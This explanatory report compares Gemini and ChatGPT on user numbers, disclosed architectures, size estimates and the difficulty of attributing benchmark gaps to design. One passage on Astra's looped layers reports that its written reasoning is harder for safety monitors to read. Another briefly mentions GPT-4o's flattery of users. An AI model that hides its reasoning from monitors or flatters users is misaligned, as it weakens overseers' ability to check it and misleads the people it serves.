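Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported one billion users for the Gemini app on 28 October 2026, fewer than the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI had reported for ChatGPT by its September conference. Comparing Alphabet's figure with the 900 million OpenAI reported in February would put Gemini ahead, but those figures are eight months apart, and ChatGPT gained 300 million users in that period.

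The two companies may also count users over different periods. OpenAI counts people who use ChatGPT in a week. If Alphabet counts people who use Gemini in a month, its total includes many who would not appear in a weekly count. For example, if a service had a billion monthly users, half of whom opened it every week and half only once a month, it would have about 616 million users in an average week. That total is the 500 million weekly users plus roughly 116 million of the others.

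Even user totals that covered the same period and defined a user the same way would reflect more than quality. Google can promote Gemini on Android phones and in its other products, and it offers students a free year. ChatGPT came first, and many people use its name for any AI assistant. In a French survey from June 2025, cited by Le Recul, 63% of generative AI users said they used ChatGPT most, and 13% said Gemini. Yet voters on Arena, who do not see the models' names, now prefer Google's models for text.

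User numbers are better evidence of a chatbot's reach than of its quality. Investors can use them to estimate how many people a company could sell subscriptions or advertisements to, and regulators to estimate how many people a fault could affect. To learn about quality from usage, a researcher would need to follow people who had both apps on the same phone, at the same price, and see which one they kept using.

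## What is known about the two architectures?

Google has described in broad terms what kind of network Gemini is, while OpenAI has disclosed much less about the models in ChatGPT. Neither company publishes the number of parameters in its main models. As a result, much of what people write about the two designs is guesswork.

The most detailed official information is about Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). "Stated" means the company itself has disclosed the information, and "outsiders" means only other people have reported it.

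| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Type of network | Stated: transformer with a sparse mixture of experts | Outsiders: transformer that runs some layers more than once |
| Number of parameters | Unknown | Unknown |
| Context window | Stated: up to 1 million tokens | Outsiders: about 1,050,000 tokens |
| Accepted inputs | Stated: text, images, audio and video | Stated: text and images |
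| Training hardware | Stated: Google's own TPU chips, number unknown | Stated: more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) |
| Training data | Stated: broad categories | Stated: broad categories and minimum amounts |
| Training compute | Unknown | Unknown |
| Post-training | Stated in outline: example answers, human preferences, reinforcement learning | Stated in outline: reinforcement learning, data made by professionals |

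### What the companies publish

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Pro on TPUs, chips that Google designs for the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. It used JAX, a library for numerical programs, and Pathways, a system that spreads one program over many chips. Google used a sparse mixture of experts for Gemini 2.5. It attributes part of Gemini 3 Pro's improvement to changes in architecture but does not name them.

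Some later model cards give less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the card for a model from July 2026, refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, on which the newer model is based, for its architecture, data and hardware. Google issued a card for Gemini 4 Argon in October, but on 23 November Google DeepMind still listed none for Carbon, Neon or Hydrogen. Judging from older models, these three are probably mixtures of experts too.

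OpenAI stopped describing its main models' designs in 2023. In its technical report on GPT-4, it called the model a transformer but withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. The GPT-5 system card described how ChatGPT chose between several models, but not how OpenAI had built each one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and training in two short paragraphs. It omits even the general list of data sources (the public internet, partners, users and human trainers) that OpenAI had given for GPT-5.6.

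The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they trained a model on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Each figure is the highest range on the form, so the text could total 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. OpenAI also trained Astra on material that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had generated.

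OpenAI collected some of Astra's training data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before it released the model. Gemini 3 Pro has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, ten months before its release. Newer data helps a model with recent events but raises the risk of contamination from recently published tests.

Google filed the same form, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reviewed these filings in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It criticised Google for using one document for models that differ significantly, and OpenAI for putting its summary on a general help page, separate from its model documentation.

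OpenAI has been more open about hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the processors behind Astra as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model*. The article at one point describes the 100,000 as server racks, which would mean 7.2 million GPUs at 72 per rack, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was counting individual GPUs.

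A chip count does not give the training compute, the total number of calculations in the training run:

Training compute = chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

OpenAI has not published the last two terms. A 90-day run would use three times as much computation as a 30-day run on the same chips.

### How a mixture of experts works

Each transformer layer has two main parts. Attention combines information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. In a mixture of experts, the layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. A common version works like this, for every token in every such layer:

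1. Attention produces a list of numbers, *h*, that represents the token in its context.
2. A small router multiplies *h* by its own learned parameters, which gives one score per expert.
3. The software keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights, *g*, that add up to 1.
4. Only those *k* experts process *h*.
5. The layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight:

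Output = *g*₁E₁(*h*) + *g*₂E₂(*h*) + … + *g*ₖEₖ(*h*)

Training adjusts the router and the experts together. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, because an expert that receives no tokens is not trained. The experts seldom specialize in subjects such as law or chemistry. The router selects experts again at every layer, often based on simple features such as punctuation or the type of word. It works inside a single model, unlike the software in the apps that picks a model for a prompt.

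Google DeepMind reports that one such network, the open model Gemma 4 26B A4B, has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them for each token. For each token, each of its 30 layers selects 8 of 128 experts and also uses one shared expert.

These figures are enough to estimate where the parameters are. Let *S* be the number of parameters that every token uses and *E* the size of one selectable expert, added up over all the layers, both in billions:

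*S* + 128*E* = 25.2

*S* + 8*E* = 3.8

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 120*E* = 21.4, so *E* is about 0.18 and *S* about 2.4. The selectable experts therefore hold about 22.8 billion parameters, or 90% of the model, and each token uses 1.4 billion of them.

If Google doubled the number of experts to 256, the model would have about 48 billion parameters, but each token would still use only about 3.8 billion of them. The network could store much more of what it learned in training with almost the same amount of calculation per token. Google gives this as the reason for the design in Gemini 3 Pro.

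The sparse model saves much more calculation than memory. The dense model in the same family, Gemma 4 31B, uses all of its 30.7 billion parameters for every token, about eight times as many as the sparse model uses. But a computer running the sparse model must still store every expert, as Raschka points out in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. At two bytes per parameter, the sparse model takes up about 50 gigabytes and the dense one 61.

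### Why open models are weak evidence about closed ones

OpenAI has also described gpt-oss, the pair of open models it released in August 2025, as mixtures of experts. The larger has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token, and the smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. This shows that OpenAI can build such networks well, which makes it somewhat more likely that ChatGPT's models are mixtures of experts too.

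It does not establish much more than that. OpenAI designed gpt-oss to process only text and to run on a single GPU or a good laptop, but it runs Astra in data centres. The open models are also more than a year older than Astra, and a company has commercial reasons to keep its newest ideas for the models it sells.

Architectures can differ even within one release. Four of the five Gemma 4 sizes are dense, while the 26B model is a mixture of experts. Someone who assumed from the 31B model that the 26B model was also dense would have been wrong.

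### Images and sound in one network

Google calls Gemini 3 Pro "natively multimodal", which means that a single network is trained on text, images and sound and can process all of them. The alternative is to connect separate models. For example, a speech recogniser could transcribe a recording for a language model to process, but the transcript would lose the speaker's tone and any background noise.

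Native multimodality can take more than one form. Most Gemma 4 models have an encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into lists of numbers that the language model can process like tokens. The 12B model has no encoders. It uses a few simple layers to convert image patches and the raw sound wave, and the main network does the rest of the processing. Google does not say in Gemini 3 Pro's model card which approach that model uses.

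A developer also has to decide how many tokens to use for each image. Gemma 4 allows between 70 and 1,120. At one frame per second, a minute of video takes 4,200 tokens at the lowest setting and 67,200 at the highest, but the lowest setting loses fine detail such as small print. Two models with similar networks could get different scores on a chart-reading test because of this setting.

OpenAI trained Astra on audio and video, but partly in the form of transcripts, captions and descriptions, because it was building a model that outputs text. The million hours of video listed in the EU summary are therefore no evidence that Astra can process video directly.

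### The reports about Astra's loops

Shortly before OpenAI released Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer. In an ordinary transformer, a token goes through each layer once, while a looped transformer sends the output of a block of layers back through the same block, with the same parameters. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice, so it does 44 layers' worth of calculation but stores the parameters of only 22.

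The evidence that Astra uses looping is strong but indirect. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping, which implies that the model uses some. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely, but notes that an ordinary network with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4 would also fit Pachocki's description.

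Estimates of the benefit of looping differ widely. Kahn cites unnamed studies in which looped networks matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka notes that running 22 layers twice takes about as much calculation as running 44 different layers once, so looping mainly saves the memory that holds the parameters. Raschka also describes SMELT, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary mixtures of experts with similar calculation per token, parameter counts and working memory. It estimated that the looped networks needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same quality. SMELT's estimate is the better guide because it comes from a like-for-like comparison.

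Safety researchers worry about loops because the intermediate results are numbers that people cannot read. Companies monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out. A looped model can still write out its reasoning, since the loops only add calculation before each token, but it may need to write less of it. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It attributed this to Astra's greater control over what it writes and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps, but neither explanation establishes whether looping played a part.

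### Estimating size from price and speed

Outsiders sometimes try to work out a model's size from how fast it writes and what it costs. To produce a token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. For a single user, this sets an approximate speed limit:

Tokens per second ≤ memory speed in bytes per second / (active parameters × bytes per parameter × number of passes)

Gemini 4 Neon generates text about three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, and Astra's output tokens cost 3.3 times as much as Neon's. These ratios don't establish that Astra has about three times as many active parameters, because batching, hardware and profit margins could each change them even if the models stayed the same.

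Servers batch many users' requests together so that they read the parameters once for the whole group. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow down each user's answer. OpenAI sells Astra in a Fast mode that is up to twice as fast for twice the price. Compared with the standard mode, Fast mode's speed would suggest a model as little as half the size, while its price would suggest one twice the size, so the two estimates could differ fourfold.

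Google and OpenAI also use different chips. Spreading a model over more chips increases the total memory speed, and storing each parameter in one byte instead of two can nearly double the speed. Neither requires changing the number of parameters.

The profit margin is unknown too. If OpenAI keeps half of Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens as profit, those tokens cost $25 to produce, and if it keeps 90%, they cost $5. GPT-6.2 Astra's lower price of $40 could reflect a smaller model, better software, cheaper hardware or a thinner margin.

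Even a perfect estimate of the work per token would not give a model's total size. By this method, Gemma 4 26B A4B would appear to have 3.8 billion parameters, less than a sixth of the real number. A looped network that runs all its layers twice would instead appear twice as large as it is.

In 2023 SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in a mixture of experts, the best-known figure for an OpenAI model. OpenAI has never confirmed it, and ChatGPT no longer offers GPT-4.

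## Can a difference in performance be traced to architecture?

If Gemini 4 Neon beats GPT-6.2 Astra on a well-made test by a margin too large for chance, that does not establish that Google designed the better network. A score depends on at least six things: the architecture, the training data, the amount of computation in training, the post-training, the settings during the test and the harness. Two finished products differ in all six, and the gap between their scores does not show how much each one contributed.

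### Two designs and two datasets

An invented example with only two of the six is enough to show the problem. Two companies each have their own network design and their own dataset, and everything else is equal. If someone trained both designs on both datasets, the models would score as follows:

| | Data 1 | Data 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 60 | 70 |
| Design 2 | 66 | 68 |

In a hypothetical case, one company's model uses design 1 and data 1 and scores 60, while its rival's uses design 2 and data 2 and scores 68. Design 2 scores 6 points higher than design 1 when both are trained on data 1, but 2 points lower when both are trained on data 2, so the rival would have scored 70 with design 1. The public sees only the scores of 60 and 68, which make design 2 look better.

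Even someone with all four scores can divide the 8-point gap in more than one way. Starting from the weaker product and changing the design first, the design earns 6 points and the data 2. Changing the data first, the data earns 10 points and the design −2. Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the effect of the design depends on the data, which statisticians call an interaction:

Interaction = (68 − 66) − (70 − 60) = −8

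If design and data didn't interact, the order in which they were changed wouldn't matter, but the public still couldn't tell how much of the 8-point difference came from each. The two published scores would fit a design that adds 8 points and data that adds none, or a design that lowers the score by 4 and data that raises it by 12.

Tracing a difference in performance to architecture is harder with real products. Two versions of each of the six ingredients give 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations, and the public sees only two. Outside testers can match the settings, at least roughly, and use the same harness for both products. But the developers control the other four ingredients, which allow 16 combinations, and outsiders still see only two of those.

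To measure the effect of one ingredient, researchers run an ablation, an experiment that changes that ingredient and holds the rest fixed. In the example, they would train design 2 on data 1 to find the missing 66.

### Three published explanations

In the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind credits architecture with part of the model's improvement over earlier families. Google observed that Gemini 3 Pro outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro on a range of benchmarks, but the card contains no ablation linking the improvement to the design. The card states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified version of an earlier model, so Google trained it afresh and could also have changed the data and the amount of computation. Google may have good internal evidence for its claim, but the claim would be true whether the new design added one point or twenty.

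Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx but found OpenAI's newest models "extremely unpleasant to work with". They blamed very heavy reinforcement learning and poor data for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. Their criticism came from their own experience with the models and matched complaints on social media, but they inferred the cause, because OpenAI does not publish its post-training data.

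The explanation is plausible. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks rewards programs that pass their tests, not considerate replies, and a model can learn to reply considerately from good examples. But hidden instructions can also change how a model replies, as OpenAI's first fix for GPT-4o's flattery showed. If SemiAnalysis is right, the difference comes from training, not architecture.

The weakest of the three explanations appeared in the magazine *IEEE Computer*. In *Much Ado About LLaMA*, Faibish (2026) used a stopwatch to time ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Meta's LLaMA from sending the prompt to the appearance of the last token. Each model did 25 tasks three times, at different times of day. On average, LLaMA took 2.45 times as long as ChatGPT and 1.40 times as long as Gemini. Faibish attributed the differences to architecture, claiming that ChatGPT was fast because of its "streaming architecture"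 and that Gemini's times varied because it searched the web.

Streaming displays each token as soon as the model produces it. A person can start reading sooner, but streaming doesn't speed up the last token, which is what Faibish timed. Web search is a tool, and Faibish had switched it on for Gemini. The times also depended on the length of the answers, the load on the servers and the type of chip. The claim is reasonable but vague if "architecture" means the whole service, including search and servers, but the times can't support a claim about the networks.

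Seven of the 25 rows are named after standard benchmarks, and their figures are probably not times. In the row for GPQA Diamond, the ratios are 1.30 for ChatGPT and 1.16 for Gemini. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it published scores on that test of 69.8% for its own model, 53.6% for GPT-4o and 60.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Dividing Meta's score by the other two gives 1.30 and 1.16. These rows seem to record how much better LLaMA scored, which the average counts as ChatGPT and Gemini being faster. Without the seven rows, the averages are about 2.9 and 1.5, and the order of the three services stays the same.

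### How much a new design adds in a fair test

Researchers who propose a new design nearly always report that it beats the old one. Other researchers check such claims by rebuilding the designs in one codebase and training them all the same way.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Google researchers Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 changes on a transformer with 223 million parameters and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. The changes that helped were mostly small, such as a different activation function (the simple curve that a layer applies to its numbers), or added parameters or computation. Others came from the same codebase that the researchers used for the test. The researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct. Mistakes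 in rebuilding the designs are therefore unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, at least for some of them.

One design that did badly, the Universal Transformer, runs the same block of layers in a loop, as GPT-6 Astra probably does. After the same number of training steps, its prediction error was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary transformer, even though it used about four times as much computation. But the SMELT study of 2026 found that looped networks needed less training compute than ordinary ones. The two studies used different networks and settings, so the result of a fair test can depend on those choices.

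Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes and a network of 1.2 billion parameters. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained the unchanged network three times with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. Across these runs, the average score over 12 tests had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. After correcting for the 19 comparisons, they found that two changes still helped, by 0.9 and 0.7 points, and five hurt performance.

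Neither improvement is firmly established. The change that added 0.7 points made training break down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained the network with the other change, Softpick, three times and compared those runs with the three baseline runs. A difference as large as the one they found would occur by luck 0.5% of the time. That would be convincing for a single comparison, but it does not meet the 0.26% threshold that corrects for making 19 comparisons. However, they did not tune the training settings for each design, so some of the designs that failed might have succeeded with different settings.

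Chance can have a much larger effect on other tests. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for academic research. Changing only the random seed moved most scores by 1 to 4 points, and by as much as 9 on a test where the model had to write out its answer. Most differences between designs were smaller than this variation.

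In a follow-up at Meta, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least ten times as many tokens, and differences between designs became visible. The study tested "Canon layers", which mix each token's numbers directly with those of the three tokens before it and add less than 0.2% to the parameters. At 8 billion parameters, they raised the average score on 13 tests from 66.9% to 67.7%. The model with Canon layers also needed about 30% fewer training tokens to match the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam.

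A design change can improve performance, but better tuning can improve it more. Allen-Zhu's ordinary transformer scored 2.5 points higher than one that Nvidia had trained at the same size, on the same data and for the same number of tokens. This gain from tuning was about three times the gain from the new layers, although the two figures use slightly different sets of tests.

Even a controlled experiment can lead researchers to credit the wrong part of a design. Allen-Zhu also compared two networks that replace attention with a running memory. Gated DeltaNet, which has the more elaborate rule for updating that memory, led the other by up to 1.1 points. When Allen-Zhu added Canon layers, which mix neighbouring tokens, to both networks, the gap shrank to 0.3 points or less. Much of the elaborate rule's advantage apparently came from mixing neighbouring tokens, which a far simpler part could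 do as well.

### How much data and post-training add

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) did the opposite experiment in *DataComp-LM*, keeping the design fixed and changing the data. They trained transformers of 7 billion parameters with a fixed recipe on 280 billion tokens of web text. They used a small model to pick out good web pages and varied only the details of that filter. MMLU scores ranged from 35% to 44%.

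In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter design on a trillion tokens from each of three public datasets. The model trained on Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-HQ scored 52% on MMLU, the one trained on the DataComp-LM project's dataset scored 40%, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The gap also depends on the test. Over 11 tests, the same three models averaged 67%, 64% and 60%, so the best and worst datasets were 7 points apart instead of 20. Nezhurina and colleagues think MMLU is especially sensitive to text that resembles instructions and worked answers. A dataset's rank can also change with the size of the network. The MixtureVitae dataset ranked eighth of nine at 0.13 billion parameters and fourth at 1.7 billion.

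A small amount of the right training data can change a model's benchmark score. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two training runs that started from the same saved network and differed only in their last phase. In one run, 7% of the text in that phase was instruction data (requests paired with good answers). That run scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a gap the developers note is enough to reorder public leaderboards.

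For post-training, the best-known case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It built two models on one pre-trained network with 671 billion parameters: V3, a general chat model, and R1, which it trained mainly by reinforcement learning to reason at length. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported these scores:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
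| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture and pre-training data as DeepSeek-V3, yet its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam was twice as high. The exam has only 30 problems, but a gap of 40 points is well outside the margin of error. Part of the gain came from R1's much longer reasoning, which uses more computation per question. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have taken R1 for a new architecture.

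MMLU appears in several of these experiments, which allows a rough comparison:

| What changed | Gain on MMLU, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Design: Canon layers, 8 billion parameters | 1.8 | Allen-Zhu |
| Data: details of the web filter | 9 | Li and colleagues |
| Data: worst to best of three datasets | 20 | Nezhurina and colleagues |
| Data: 7% instruction text in the last phase | about 7 | *Index SLM Technical Report* |
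| Post-training: V3 to R1 | 2.3 | DeepSeek |

The table doesn't prove that data always matters more than design. Canon layers are one small change, and a company may combine many. Replacing an older kind of network with a transformer would make a much larger difference than any row in the table. V3 already scored close to the maximum, which left R1 little room to improve. The data studies compare good datasets with poor ones, but OpenAI and Google both have large teams and plenty of money for data, so their datasets may differ much less. Still, their models are often only a few points apart, and a modest difference in data or tuning could produce a gap of that size, so nobody can attribute it to architecture without ruling those causes out.

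### Dense against sparse in Gemma 4

Google's open Gemma 4 family, with its dense networks and one mixture of experts, comes closer to a controlled comparison of two designs from one company. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the scores, and the model card from Google DeepMind gives most of the sizes:

| | Dense 31B | Mixture of experts 26B A4B | Dense E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
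| Parameters used per token | 30.7 billion | 3.8 billion | about 4.5 billion |
| Layers | 60 | 30 | 42 |
| Chips used in pre-training | 10,240 | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| MMLU Pro | 85.2% | 82.6% | 69.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3% | 82.3% | 58.6% |
| Long-document retrieval (MRCR v2) | 66.4% | 44.1% | 25.4% |
| Terminal Bench Hard | 36.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

The mixture of experts loses to the 31B model on every test in the table. The gap is only about four questions on GPQA Diamond, but 22 points on long documents and command-line tasks. The mixture of experts beats E4B, which does a similar amount of calculation per token, on every test, including by 24 points on GPQA Diamond. So the dense design looks better when the two networks have roughly the same total size, and the sparse design looks better when they do roughly the same amount of calculation per token. Both comparisons are valid, so whether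 a mixture of experts is better depends on which quantity is held equal.

The 31B model also has twice as many layers as the mixture of experts, and Google trained it on more chips but does not say for how long. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, points out that Google published the number of training tokens for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 but not for any Gemma 4 model. If Google also trained the 31B model on more text, some of the model's lead comes from the extra training.

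Kili Technology used the same release to argue that training data caused the improvement. Google's largest Gemma model grew only from 27 to 31 billion parameters between generations, yet its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 20.8% to 89.2%. Google described its training methods as similar to before, so Kili Technology concluded that the data must explain the rise. But as the company notes elsewhere in the article, the Gemma 4 models wrote out their reasoning before answering and the Gemma 3 model did not. DeepSeek's results suggest that this difference alone might account for much of the rise. Kili Technology's argument works only if it considered every possible cause, and the company has a commercial interest in data being the answer.

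### What does follow from the design

Some differences come from architecture and can be identified without a score. A network with no way to take in sound can't answer questions about a recording, however good its data. Gemma 4's 12B model accepts audio, but the larger 31B model doesn't. A network that can take in sound still needs training on it before it can answer such questions.

The computing resources needed to run a model also depend closely on its design. Google DeepMind says that the 26B mixture of experts runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model, as its 3.8 billion active parameters would suggest. To process a text of 32,000 tokens, it also needs about a quarter as much memory for intermediate results as the dense 31B model, 0.28 gigabytes against 1.10. A company can work out these figures before training begins, but not the price it will charge.

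Design can also limit an ability in a way that average scores hide. Allen-Zhu gave each model a few sentences stating people's birth years, mixed with 500 unrelated tokens, and asked for one of the years. Networks that use a running memory instead of attention did worse than transformers of the same size, at all three sizes tested. Because the data and the size were the same, this weakness can be traced to the design. Yet the best of these networks scored higher than the ordinary transformer on the average of 13 standard tests, 68.2% to 66.9% at 8 billion parameters. Someone choosing a network for long documents by that average would have chosen the wrong one.

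Developers can also measure such effects much more easily than outsiders can. One of Allen-Zhu's largest runs used about 40,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H200s and cost roughly $100,000. The 100,000 processors that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra could do that much work in under half an hour. Google and OpenAI can therefore run hundreds of small ablations before each big run, and very likely do. Google's sentence about Gemini 3 Pro may be based on such ablations.

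Small gains can also compound. If five design changes each cut the training tokens needed by 30%, and their effects were independent, a company would need only 17% of the tokens for the same result (0.7⁵). But the effects often overlap. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, one change to attention added 0.4 points and another added 0.5, while the two together added 0.2. The runs are noisy, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is well short of the 0.9 expected if the gains added.

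A small ablation may also mislead the company that runs it. Zhao and colleagues' change helped at 1.2 billion parameters but broke down at 3 billion. In Allen-Zhu's simpler running-memory network, Canon layers saved 62% of the training tokens at 1.3 billion parameters but only 24% at 8 billion. A developer that relied on small runs alone would have expected too much of both. OpenAI and Google have to extrapolate much further, since they can't repeat their largest training runs just to test one layer.

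### When one model learns from another

Developers sometimes use a method called distillation, in which they train one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. Some of the student's score then comes from the teacher, which may have had a different design, different data and far more computation.

DeepSeek measured how large the effect can be by training two versions of an open 32-billion-parameter network from Alibaba's Qwen family. The version trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, and the version trained on examples written by R1 scored 72.6%. With 30 problems, that gap is only just outside the margin of error, but it is in the expected direction. A comparison between the second version and a rival model would partly be a comparison between R1 and the rival.

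In the two-by-two example, suppose that a model with design 1 had written much of data 2. Some of design 2's 68 points would then come from design 1, but they would appear in the table as an effect of data. This happens in real studies. Nemotron-CC, the best dataset in the study by Nezhurina and colleagues and the one that Allen-Zhu used, consists partly of web pages that a language model has rewritten. Nvidia found that models trained on it scored 3 points higher than models trained on DataComp-LM and 7 points higher than models trained on FineWeb-Edu. Part of this apparent gain from better data comes from the earlier model that rewrote the pages.

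Both companies train their models on text generated by other models. OpenAI has disclosed that it used material from three earlier GPT models for Astra. Google DeepMind lists "AI-generated synthetic data" among the sources for Gemini 3 Pro but does not name the model that generated it. If a company uses its own models to generate training data, its new models inherit the effects of its earlier choices, so a comparison of two current designs also partly compares the models that came before them.

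ChatGPT and Gemini may also have been trained on each other's output, since the web contains a great deal of text from both and crawlers will collect it. In preparing Gemma 4, Google DeepMind filtered out "mistaken self-identification data", which probably means examples in which an assistant gives the wrong name or maker. Such examples most likely come from other companies' assistants. The filter is not evidence that Google deliberately trained on a rival's answers, and removing the wrong names doesn't remove whatever else a model could learn from those answers. Training on each other's output would tend to make the two companies' models more alike, so a small performance gap between them is weak evidence that their designs are equally good.

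### What would settle a claim

Each kind of claim about the cause of a difference needs its own experiment:

| Claim | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| A new architecture improved Gemini | Google trains the old and new designs on the same data with the same computation, at several sizes, and publishes all the scores |
| Post-training made Astra unpleasant to work with | OpenAI post-trains one base network in two ways, and people who don't know which is which rate the answers |
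| Better data explains Gemma 4's gains | Google trains the Gemma 4 design on Gemma 3's data and tests both with the same reasoning setting |
| ChatGPT is faster because of its network | Someone runs both networks on the same chips, with the same batch size and answers of equal length |

Outsiders can't run any of these on the closed models, but they can check a company's method on its open models by post-training the published base network again.

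A comparison at "the same computation" has to define that phrase, as the Gemma 4 scores show. Two designs can match in total parameters, calculations per token or total training compute. A careful study reports which of these it matched and, if possible, the results when matching the others. It also tunes both designs equally, because a new design with well-chosen settings will often beat an old one with poor settings. Allen-Zhu, for example, trained every design at its two or three best learning rates, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

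Several training runs are necessary because a single run may be lucky. The formula for the number of test questions also gives the number of runs per design, if σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs:

Runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

With the 0.2-point variation that Zhao and colleagues measured, about three runs per design would detect a half-point gap. Variation can reach a full point on single tests, and detecting a one-point gap would then take 16 runs per design. For two designs, that is 32 runs, which would cost $3.2 million for an 8-billion-parameter model at $100,000 a run. Most universities could not afford that, but it is small compared with the cost of training a model like Astra.

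Companies could publish such results without revealing their data or the size of their main models. Narang and colleagues did much of this work at Google, and their 2021 paper reported both failed and successful designs, including an early mixture of experts.
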